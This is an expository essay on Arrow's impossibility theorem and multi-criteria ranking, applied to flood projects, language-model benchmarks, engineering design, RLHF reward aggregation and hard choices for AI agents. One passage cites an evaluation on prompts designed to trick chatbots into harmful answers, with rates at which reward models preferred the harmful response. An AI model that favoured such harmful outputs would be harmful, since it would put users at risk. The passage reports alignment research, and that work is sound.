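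The set is decisive for x over y, so x ranks above y overall. By weak Pareto, w ranks above x and y ranks above z. The overall ranking is transitive, so w ranks above z. This holds however w and z are ordered on the other criteria, so by independence w ranks above z overall whenever it ranks above z on every criterion in the set. Similar arguments cover pairs that include x or y.

The next step makes the set smaller. Divide a decisive set of two or more criteria into two parts, and suppose the rankings are these:

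| Criteria | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| One part of the decisive set | x, y, z |
| The other part | y, z, x |
| All remaining criteria | z, x, y |

Both parts put y above z, so y is above z overall. If x is also above z overall, the part with the order x, y, z has prevailed alone, because every other criterion puts z above x. By independence it would always prevail on that pair, so it is decisive. If x is not above z overall, z is at least level with x, and because y is above z, y must also be above x. Only the part with the order y, z, x puts y above x, so that part is decisive.

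Either way, a smaller set is decisive for one pair and therefore, by contagion, for every pair. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive criterion, which is a dictator. Unrestricted domain is needed because the proof relies on particular combinations of rankings, including the three orders in the table. Accuracy, time and length rank GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 in these same three orders.

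Independence requires the rule to settle each pair separately, but transitivity links the pairs. If x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x must rank above z, whatever the criteria imply about x and z alone. Endriss and Grandi (2016) prove in *Graph Aggregation* that the same conflict arises for other structures in which some links force others, for example when several ways of sorting items into groups must be combined into one.

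Relaxing transitivity slightly doesn't help much. Suppose it applies only to strict preferences, so that x can tie with y and y with z even though x ranks above z. Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining conditions then allow only *oligarchies*, in which x ranks above y if every criterion in some fixed group places it higher, and y cannot rank above x if any criterion in that group places x higher. If homes and habitat both belong to the group, flood projects A and B tie and both rank above C. This result is defensible, but it only repeats what dominance already established.

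### Two kinds of independence

Arrow's independence condition concerns what happens when the rankings change and the list of options stays the same. It is easy to confuse with option-set independence, which concerns changes to the list. Arrow contributed to the confusion by motivating his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the list of available candidates changes in that example, while the voters' preferences presumably don't.

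The weighted sum on fixed scales has option-set independence but fails Arrow's condition. With equal weights, project B leads project A by 70 to 65. Suppose better plans raise A's habitat index from 50 to 70. A is still ahead on homes and B is still ahead on habitat, so neither criterion's ranking has changed, but A now leads by 75 to 70. A faithful ranking should be able to respond to this change, but Arrow's condition forbids it.

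A rule can also satisfy Arrow's condition without having option-set independence. Suppose an aid ranks projects by homes when the list has three projects and by habitat when it has four. For any given list, the order of A and B depends only on how they compare on each criterion, as Arrow requires. But if someone adds a fourth project, A and B swap places.

For rules that use only rankings, option-set independence is stronger than Arrow's condition. If the order of x and y never depends on the other options, an analyst can remove all the others without changing it. The rule can then use only the order of x and y on each criterion, as Arrow's condition requires. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) treats the two properties as equivalent. That is correct if Arrow's condition also applies between lists of different lengths, but on a fixed list the rule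 that switches from homes to habitat is a counterexample.

The theorem therefore limits which tests of a faithful ranking an aid can pass together. If an aid uses only the criteria's rankings, respects dominance and has option-set independence, then either one criterion is a dictator or the aid cannot produce a ranked list for some combinations of those rankings.

### Which rankings can occur

Unrestricted domain is the condition most open to challenge when the voters are criteria. Arrow imposed it because we may not know in advance what people want, so the rule has to work for any set of preferences. But he also accepted that prior knowledge can justify a narrower domain. If we know that everyone dividing a pie is selfish, the rule needn't cover people who want a smaller piece. We usually know much more about criteria. A longer flood wall tends to protect more homes and disturb more of the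 river, and a larger language model tends to be more accurate and slower.

Some restrictions on the domain guarantee that majorities never form a circle. The best known is *single-peakedness*, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if an analyst can place all the options along one line so that, on every criterion, options get worse with distance from the best one in either direction. The line must be the same for all the criteria, but the best option can differ. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the MMLU questions on human ageing, where each of three models is best on one metric:

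| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Answer length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

The order of the rows is a suitable line, because accuracy falls from top to bottom, speed rises, and length is best in the middle. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106 on two, so majority comparisons rank GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 third.

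Three options fit on such a line exactly when one of them is never last, because the option in the middle can't be the worst on any criterion. In the formal logic example, each model is last on one metric, so no such line exists.

Single-peakedness prevents circles because it gives the criteria a middle position. Suppose there is an odd number of criteria, sorted by where their best options lie on the line, and let m be the best option of the middle criterion. Any option to the right of m loses to it, because m is better on every criterion whose best option lies at m or further left, and these criteria make up a majority. The same argument works for options to the left, so m beats every other option. If the analyst removes m, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so another option beats everything that is left. Repeating this produces a full ranking that agrees with every majority.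 On this domain, pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

### How often criteria have this structure

Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models against 42 sets of three to six metrics, or 3,486 settings. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%). They also checked two other conditions that rule out circles when the number of metrics is odd. The first requires that any group of models can be split in two so that, on each metric, one part is entirely above the other. It held on all subjects in 1,208 settings. The second, which also works with an even number of metrics, requires that no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models. It held on all subjects in 461 settings. At least one of the three conditions held on all subjects in 1,620 settings.

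These figures depend heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly they match an answer's wording. The other two measure time and length. The table covers the settings with three metrics and counts each subject separately.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majorities form a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for time or length | 82.39% | 99.94% |
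| One for accuracy, plus time and length | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The 99.94% is much less reassuring than it looks, because when two accuracy metrics agree, they outvote the third metric and the "majority" ranking is just the accuracy ranking. The two metrics are then in the same position as Zelig. The last row is the most relevant to a flood board because its metrics measure three different things. In almost a fifth of those cases, the majorities did not form a ranking.

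Majorities are also more likely to be consistent when there are fewer models to rank. Even if three metrics ranked three models at random, the majorities would form a consistent ranking 94% of the time. With nine models, this would happen only 14% of the time, but in the real results with three metrics it happened 80% of the time. The metrics' rankings clearly have some structure, even if duplicate accuracy metrics account for part of it.

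How an aid breaks ties can also affect whether a set of rankings counts as single-peaked. The count of 1,426 comes from putting tied models in alphabetical order. Reverse alphabetical order gives 1,342, and only 1,208 settings pass under both orders, so the result can depend on the models' names.

Single-peakedness was much rarer in OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems on which Gordienko and colleagues compared seven methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the 80 datasets had single-peaked rankings, and only four met the condition about splitting groups. But the majorities formed a ranking on 40 datasets, and one method beat all the others on another 21. The conditions are therefore enough to prevent circular majorities but not necessary.

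Gordienko and colleagues recommend using the majority ranking when there is one. Otherwise, the user should choose the option that beats every other, if one exists. If none does, the user should take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and choose within that group according to the purpose, for example by accuracy. The advice is sensible for a single decision, but Arrow's theorem still applies. Suppose an aid uses the majority ranking when one exists and ranks by accuracy when the majorities form a circle. It always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. The order of two options can change because a third has moved on some criterion and created a circle.

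The value of a restricted domain also depends on when the aid's designers must choose a rule. The flood board can first measure its three projects and check whether they form a cycle. The designers of a score for lung patients must choose a rule before they know who will be on the list. They would need a reason to expect that all future rankings will have the right structure, and past lists are only partial evidence of that.

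### Magnitudes and comparability

Arrow deliberately restricted the rule to rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". A weighted sum escapes the theorem by doing the equivalent for criteria, adding points for homes to points for habitat. Its rankings can't be circular, it respects dominance, and neither criterion has to be a dictator.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of information that Arrow had excluded. *Measurability* concerns how large the differences are on one criterion, and *comparability* concerns how they relate to differences on another. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when scores are measurable but not comparable, so knowing the size of the differences on each criterion is not enough to avoid it.

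The flood projects illustrate why. Suppose the zero point and unit of each value scale are arbitrary, and nothing connects the scales. Then A's 80 and B's 60 on homes could equally be 100 and 0, or 3 and 2. If the rule must compare A and B without using other options, and must give the same answer for every equivalent choice of numbers, it can use only which project scores higher on each criterion. The rule therefore relies only on rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

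A weighted sum avoids this because its weights set how much a unit on one scale is worth on the other. Rescaling the count of homes without adjusting the weights can therefore reverse the order of A and B, as with the min-max scales. Somebody has to justify the trade-off rate, even when the count of homes is precise.

In a few cases, the justification comes from outside the decision. Okasha, whose argument Gaertner summarises, gives the example of choosing between scientific hypotheses by how probable each was beforehand and how probable it makes the evidence. Bayesian statisticians multiply these two probabilities, so nobody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Jacob Stegenga objects that criteria such as simplicity and scope usually give only rankings that can't be compared with one another. The flood board's criteria are more like simplicity and scope, because no law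 of probability relates homes to habitat.

Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich proposed a less demanding approach, in which evaluators assess every option on every criterion using the same set of verbal grades. The board might call 600 homes "good" and a habitat index of 80 "very good". Members may find this easier than stating a rate, but they still have to decide that "good" for homes is worth as much as "good" for habitat.

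### Does the theorem apply to engineers?

Arrow and Hervé Raynaud wrote a book about the analogy between voters and criteria, *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986). Engineering teams routinely score alternatives on a list of requirements, but Scott and Antonsson concluded in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem has "only indirect application" in engineering design. According to Gaertner, they argued that engineers measure most variables on an external scale, and that for almost every requirement less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. They inferred that preferences are commonly single-peaked.

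Gaertner answers with four car designs that fit this description:

| Design | Weight in kg (lower is better) | Power per tonne (higher is better) | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 300 | 6,300 |
| b | 1,050 | 314 | 6,600 |
| c | 1,100 | 318 | 7,000 |
| d | 1,300 | 308 | 6,200 |

Design a beats b on weight and cost, b beats d on weight and power, and d beats a on power and cost. Each requirement gives a consistent ranking on its own scale, but single-peakedness requires one arrangement of the designs along a line on which all three rankings have a single peak. Scott and Antonsson pointed out that designs must satisfy hard constraints, such as a maximum stress or a safety regulation. Constraints can shorten the list of designs, but as Gaertner notes, there is no reason they should give the remaining rankings the structure that single-peakedness requires.

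Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies both to a team of engineers who disagree and to a single engineer with several criteria. Criteria are rarely equally important, and Franssen considered whether this makes them different from voters, whom elections treat equally. The theorem still applies because Arrow's conditions exclude a dictator but don't require equal treatment.

Other engineers accept that the theorem applies but doubt that it matters much. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that a popular chart for comparing designs in pairs gives the same results as the Borda count, which violates independence. They call the theoretical consequences "devastating" but question whether the practical ones are. Sana and colleagues provide some support for this doubt. They took 1,070 Scottish local elections, removed one candidate at a time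 and measured how much the order of the others changed. Borda was the most stable of the five voting rules they compared.

However, all five rules violate independence, so this shows only that Borda does better than some other unstable rules. An election also has far more voters than a design has criteria. With three criteria, losing one place on one of them changes an option's average place by a third of a place, which may be why adding a single model so often reordered the language models. An engineering team can check how stable its own ranking is by removing each design in turn and recalculating the order.

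Much of the disagreement is about what information engineers have. Franssen is right about any method that uses only rankings, including pairwise majority and the Borda count. Scott and Antonsson are right that engineers usually know more than rankings, but kilograms and prices only make each criterion measurable. To compare the criteria, the engineer also has to say how much extra cost a lighter car is worth. If the engineer accepts that rate, a weighted sum based on it gives a ranking that Arrow's theorem doesn't undermine. However, any set of weights produces an order without cycles, even if the weights are importance ratings that nobody has checked as trade-offs.

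## Combining the values of several people

A weighted sum avoids Arrow's theorem only if somebody supplies the trade-off rates, and the members of a board may accept different ones. A decision aid for the whole board therefore has to combine the members' values as well as the criteria. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. An analyst can pool everyone's choices and fit one formula to them, fit a formula for each person and count each formula's output as a vote, or combine the weights in those individual formulas directly. The three methods can produce different rankings for the same people.

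### Averaging weights or counting votes

On the original scales, flood project A scores 50 + 30w and project B scores 80 − 20w, where w is the weight on homes. Suppose the board's three members give homes weights of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.2.

| | Weight on homes | Score of A | Score of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.65 | 69.5 | 67 | A |
| Second member | 0.65 | 69.5 | 67 | A |
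| Third member | 0.2 | 56 | 76 | B |
| Average | 0.5 | 65 | 70 | B |

Option A wins a vote by two to one, but option B scores higher under the members' average weight, because two members prefer A by only 2.5 points each while the third prefers B by 20.

Averaging takes these differences in strength into account. It also never overrules a unanimous board, because an option that scores higher for every member scores higher on average. But it assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. The common scales give each member the same number of points to distribute, even though the third member may not care much which project the board builds. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the first member claimed a weight of 1, the average would rise to 0.62 and A would win.

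A vote between two projects gives nobody a reason to exaggerate and doesn't compare one person's points with another's. With two criteria, the board could get the same result by using the median weight, here 0.65. If the number of members is odd, the median member is in the majority on every pair of projects, so the majorities can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three or more criteria, the weights don't lie along a single line, and cycles are possible. Voting also ignores how strongly the losers preferred the other project. If the board faced ten choices like this one, the third member would lose all ten votes, each time getting a project they scored much lower than the alternative.

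### How a reward model combines its raters

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two responses, a *reward model* learns to score responses from these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a rater chooses response a over response b with probability

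P(a over b) = e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))),

where u is a response's score. This is Luce's rule for a list of two. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. Each response gets one score, whoever judged it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that if raters have different values, this fitting decides between them, although developers usually treat their disagreements as noise.

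*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a model fitted to several people's pooled comparisons ranks responses in Borda order, which is the order of their average win rates against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank responses by their observed average win rates.

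On the flood list, A beats B in two thirds of the members' choices and always beats C, so its average win rate is 83%, compared with 67% for B. Suppose a contractor submits two slightly worse versions of B, one scoring 59 on homes and 79 on habitat, and the other 58 and 78. All three members prefer B to both copies, so B's win rate rises to 83%. A's falls to 75% because the third member prefers the copies to A, and B now ranks first. The same thing would happen if the contractor added only one copy but it was shown twice as often as the other projects.

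Near-copies are common in training data because a language model often gives the same answer in many wordings. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argued that reward learning should be insensitive to clones and noted that the Borda count is not. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard training fails this test and proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble others. Their guarantee assumes that similar responses have similar value to every rater and that win rates in the data match those in the population. The developer must also choose how to measure similarity, which determines what counts as a copy.

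One advantage of Borda is that it favours responses most raters find acceptable over ones that divide them, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. Sana and colleagues also found that Borda respected majority preferences best of the five rules in the Scottish elections described earlier. Some developers replace divided verdicts with the majority's verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the resulting order follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority.

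The same hidden aggregation occurs when raters apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness data did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that nobody had chosen.

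They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the low end of the range. This penalises responses that raters score very differently. It cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### When training overrules everyone

Real reward models can't give each response an arbitrary score, because they have to score responses that nobody has rated. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score responses by a weighted sum of their features. It assumes that each person's ranking also comes from such a sum, that everybody ranks all the responses, and that training minimises a convex loss, such as the standard Bradley-Terry loss. For some groups of people, the trained model ranks one response above another even though everyone prefers the second. It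 can also contradict a consistent majority ranking that a weighted sum could have reproduced.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles as the voters, which makes unanimity the same as dominance. Its construction leads to small examples, such as one in which two thirds of the judgements follow helpfulness and one third follow harmlessness.

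| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Learned reward, relative to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Q | 0.02 | 60.02 | −0.002 |
| R | 30.4 | 19.2 | 0.53 |
| S | 37.6 | 5 | 0.87 |

Q is better than P on both principles but gets a lower reward. Two thirds of the judgements favour R and S over P, and these vote shares largely determine how far apart the rewards should be. With only two weights to adjust, the model can match those gaps only by giving both principles a negative weight, about −0.05 per point. The comparison of P with Q should prevent this, but the two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the model's fit. Averaging the principles' own weights would have ranked Q above P.

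Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. The proofs don't establish how common such failures are. For linear rewards, the researchers restored unanimity by changing the data so that the comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses evenly and every difference is the same size. At least two voters must also have different priorities. Developers can rescale the differences, but they may need new data to cover all directions evenly.

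Ge and colleagues instead proposed a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some weighted sum can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. This rule assumes that each person's ranking fits a weighted sum. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) dropped this assumption by allowing a small correction to each response's weighted sum. These corrections can't be applied to new responses, so they also trained the weights to break as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible. On a real dataset, their weights broke 16.12% fewer of these preferences than weights from standard training did. They also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say that it can be corrected without changing the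 result.

### How much average welfare can training lose?

A rule can respect unanimity and still serve people badly on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own values, in which a number β multiplies the difference in value. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the response they prefer. The main results concern a single prompt and unlimited data.

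Inconsistent choices can be useful here because they show how strong a preference is. Suppose the flood board's scores, divided by 100, are the members' values. If β is 5, the first two members choose A over B only 53% of the time, and the third chooses B 73% of the time. A wins 44% of the pooled choices, so B comes out ahead, as it does on average weight. If β is 50, A wins 52% of the pooled choices and comes out ahead, as it does in the vote. A reward model trained on careful raters (high β) could therefore rank the projects differently from one trained on hesitant raters (low β) with the same values.

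Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose 9.2% of people value option X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and everything else at 0.04. X is worth 0.092 on average and each other option 0.036. But every option wins half its comparisons, so the data can't identify X. Procaccia and colleagues give a related result for a population of two people and only two options, where no method can always recover the average rewards. If an option wins 75% of comparisons, both people may mildly prefer it, or one may be nearly indifferent and the other may value it enormously more.

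The methods differ in how much they add to this minimum. With no limit on how far training can change the language model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 when β is 5. Developers normally limit the change, and the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare each of two responses with a third that the model almost never produces. The scores reflect how each does against the third, and training then uses them to choose between the first two. It is not known whether distortion can grow exponentially when raters compare responses in the proportions the model produces them. If the selection of one response for a pair depends on the other, β alone does not limit the distortion.

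*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the minimum in all these settings. It searches for a mixture of responses that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted mixture. It produces a probability of choosing each response, but a decision aid needs a ranked list.

The results also apply to rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between pairs of anonymous chatbots. When β is large, the top model could in the worst case be about β times less useful to the average user than another on the list, according to Gölz and colleagues' analysis. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the ranking can depend on which pairs users see.

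### Giving each group a share

Averaging people's values can leave the same people on the losing side year after year. Baharav and colleagues ask for a fixed set of weights that is *proportional* over time, so that a group making up 40% of the population agrees with the order of at least 40% of pairs of options.

If 60% of people hold one set of weights and 40% hold the exact opposite, the ordinary average points the same way as the majority's weights, so the minority disagrees with how it ranks every pair of options. Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean*, which treats each person's weights as an arrow and finds the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. In this example, it lies 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's. If options are spread evenly in every direction, the share of pairs that two arrows rank the same way is 1 − angle/180°,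 so the angular mean matches the majority's ranking on exactly 60% of pairs and the minority's on 40%. The researchers prove that, with options spread this way, the angular mean always matches each group's ranking on a share of pairs at least as large as the group's share of people.

Proportionality has a strange drawback in this case. The arrow is 72° from one group's arrow and 108° from the other's, so it points mostly towards criteria that neither group cares about. These criteria act like a lottery in which each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size.

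Baharav and colleagues tested the method on weights fitted to people's judgements about food donations, kidney patients and self-driving cars. The ordinary average and the angular mean were nearly identical when all the features were used. The researchers then kept only the two features on which people differed most, to create more disagreement. The table shows their results converted to the share of pairs on which the worst-served person agreed with the ranking.

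| Data | People | Ordinary average, all features | Ordinary average, two features | Angular mean, two features | Sequential Borda, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 19 | 58% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Kidney patients | 404 | 33% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Self-driving cars | 137 | 81% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 22% |

The angular mean met the standard every time, but the standard is easy to meet for one person among 404, whose share is 0.25% of pairs. The last column shows a method that repeatedly selects the Borda winner and then reduces the influence of the people who supported it. This method does much better, but it has no fixed weights to publish and, like the Borda count, is sensitive to added options.

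On the flood board, the angular mean gives homes a weight of 0.51, so B still wins. All three members want more homes and better habitat, which keeps their arrows within 90° of one another. If the options were evenly spread, even the ordinary average would therefore give every minority its share, but real flood projects aren't. Once the board has removed dominated projects, every remaining pair involves a conflict between homes and habitat, and the members may agree on far fewer pairs than the theorem assumes.

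### Who answers, and what the answers measure

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. On the flood list, the third member could rank C above A, even though C is worse on both criteria. This would lower A's win rate from 83% to 67%, level with B's. One rater among thousands has much less influence, but an organised group could have more.

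The choice of raters also matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Recruiting more low-income raters would correct a biased sample. But if low-income students are a minority of the users, training on a representative sample would still teach the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though the information matters far more to them than leaving it out matters to the other users.

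Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, doubt that fixed preferences are the right input. People may appeal to the same value and reach opposite conclusions. One person defends a polluting factory because its jobs help the community, and another opposes it because its pollution harms the community. Giving "community" a high weight wouldn't settle their dispute. Values also change over time, and people may accept a short-term compromise without giving up the value behind it, so a single choice can be a poor guide to what they want. This objection is especially strong for pooled choices, which often don't record people's reasons or whether they still agree. Answers to the same question can also vary from day to day, as the kidney studies found.

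Tzeng and Dignum call aggregation "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimization problem". In their example, residents, developers and advocacy groups discuss a city plan, and the planner then revises it. Discussion can change the options as well as the weights. If the flood board's engineers could redesign the wall to score 75 on homes and 78 on habitat, all three members would prefer it to both A and B, and the board would no longer have to choose between the average and the vote.

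## When options cannot be put in one order

Engineers can't always find a redesign that everyone prefers. If projects A and B are the only serious candidates, a board member may study both for weeks and still be unable to put either first. This can happen for four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | The member gives homes a weight of exactly 0.6, so A and B both score 68 | Tossing a coin |
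| Missing facts | A might protect 700 homes or 900 | A better survey |
| Uncertain weights | The member has a trade-off rate, but the analyst knows it only roughly | More careful questions |
| Incommensurable values | The member has all the facts and, after reflection, accepts no single rate | Neither a survey nor more questions |

Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that this is a relation between options, not between criteria. Homes and habitat are very different goods, but A is still clearly better than C. A weighted sum can't represent incommensurable options because it always gives one option a higher total or gives both the same total.

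### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options cannot be put in one order relies on making one of them slightly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the original careers are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

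An analyst can ask the flood board the same question. Suppose a member can't choose between A and B, and the engineers then find a way for A to protect ten more homes. If her weight on homes is exactly 0.6, she will now choose A, which leads by 68.6 to 68. If she still can't choose, she didn't judge A and B to be equal. But her answer doesn't show which of the other three reasons applies, because a member who lacks facts or is unsure of her trade-off rate would also hesitate over ten homes.

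Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that the options can still be compared because they can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly worse than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable people incomparable. Every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, must therefore be comparable with Mozart.

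In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, many harmless steps can lead to a false conclusion.

The main reply to the small-improvement argument also appeals to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than B. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that the argument fails to distinguish this indeterminacy from real incomparability. Other philosophers think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, but that we can't tell which. On this view, the improved legal career might be better than the musical one even if no one can tell.

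All three accounts predict the same hesitation, so watching people choose won't show which is correct, but a decision aid can often work without knowing. According to one popular theory of vagueness, "A is better than B" is true only if it holds under every acceptable way of making "better" precise. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. In both cases, an analyst can represent the judgement by a set of acceptable weights, some of which favour A and some B. The ignorance account differs because it implies that there is a right answer, which the board could get wrong. But if nobody can find that answer, the analyst still has only a range of weights.

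### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise incommensurable options because their designers build them to optimise. An agent that maximises a single score always ranks one option above the other or scores them as equal. Some agents instead produce the *Pareto set*, which contains every option that no other option dominates. A and B both belong to it, but so would a project that scored 81 on homes and 0 on habitat. That project beats A only for someone who gives homes more than 98% of the weight, so the Pareto set can't separate hard choices from easy ones.

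Data about past choices don't solve this problem. Someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over, and Wang notes that the record looks the same in each case. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, worries that an aid trained on such records will present hard choices as easy ones. Users would then miss the chance to decide for themselves what matters most, often in important choices such as which career to pursue.

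One objection is that language models readily call a choice hard and explain why. Wang replies that they only play the part of a decision maker by predicting text and do not pursue the objectives themselves. That may be true, but a board seeking advice needs a correct warning, whether or not the adviser has objectives of its own. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn which choices people find incommensurable. In practice, few people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty when they label the training data. The small-improvement question would help them identify indifference, since they can answer it without knowing what incommensurability is, but it would not help with uncertainty.

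Wang argues against treating a model's indecision, such as nearly equal probabilities for A and B, as a warning, because uncertainty and exact equality produce the same probabilities. Position effects like those in the Qwen experiments can also make a model look undecided when it hasn't compared the options.

Wang concedes that ordinary software can't recognise hard choices either, and that people have used it for decades without complaint. The problem matters more for AI agents because they do more general work with less supervision. But Wang doesn't recommend that agents always stop and ask, because a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous.

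Wang also sketches, but does not test, a remedy in which an agent contains several scoring models with slightly different weights. If all the models rank the same option first, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the agent reports a hard choice. With weights of 0.5 and 0.7 on homes, the two models would order A and B differently, but both would rank A and B above C. Adding ten homes to the 800 that A protects wouldn't change this. A would have to protect more than 900 homes before both models ranked it first.

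This remedy narrows Wang's original claim. Each model in the group still optimises, so the limitation comes from relying on one score. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, which also uses many weights but assumes that one of them is correct, though it isn't known which. The arithmetic can be the same in both, so whoever supplies the weights has to record whether they represent uncertainty or several acceptable judgements.

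### Is every weighting arbitrary?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a stronger claim, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so "there are no correct weights" to discover. A system that moderates online content has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and Spizzirri considers any fixed weighting of these indefensible. Producing a Pareto set only postpones the difficulty, because when the system acts, it must still apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

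People do, however, make defensible trade-offs between different values every day. A town that pays for a pedestrian crossing but not for a footbridge at every junction has weighed safety against cost and can give reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the existence of several values does not alone make options incommensurable. Some weights are clearly wrong even if no single weight is correct. For example, a board that sacrificed an entire habitat to protect ten more homes would struggle to defend its decision.

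Spizzirri's argument is more convincing against precise numbers. The flood board might be able to explain why its weight on homes should be between 0.5 and 0.7, but not why it should be 0.57. This is a serious problem for choosing between A and B, since B wins at 0.57 and A wins at 0.63, but not for the comparison with C, which loses at every weight.

Bontempi takes almost the opposite view to Spizzirri, holding that human and artificial values can be aligned only in a common space where they can be measured. But the method described earlier, which infers a rate of exchange from the decisions a person accepts, assumes that the person is optimising. If a board member picks B this month but would pick A next month, her choices imply a rate above 6.7 homes per habitat point and then a rate below it. This could happen without her changing her mind if she never had a rate.

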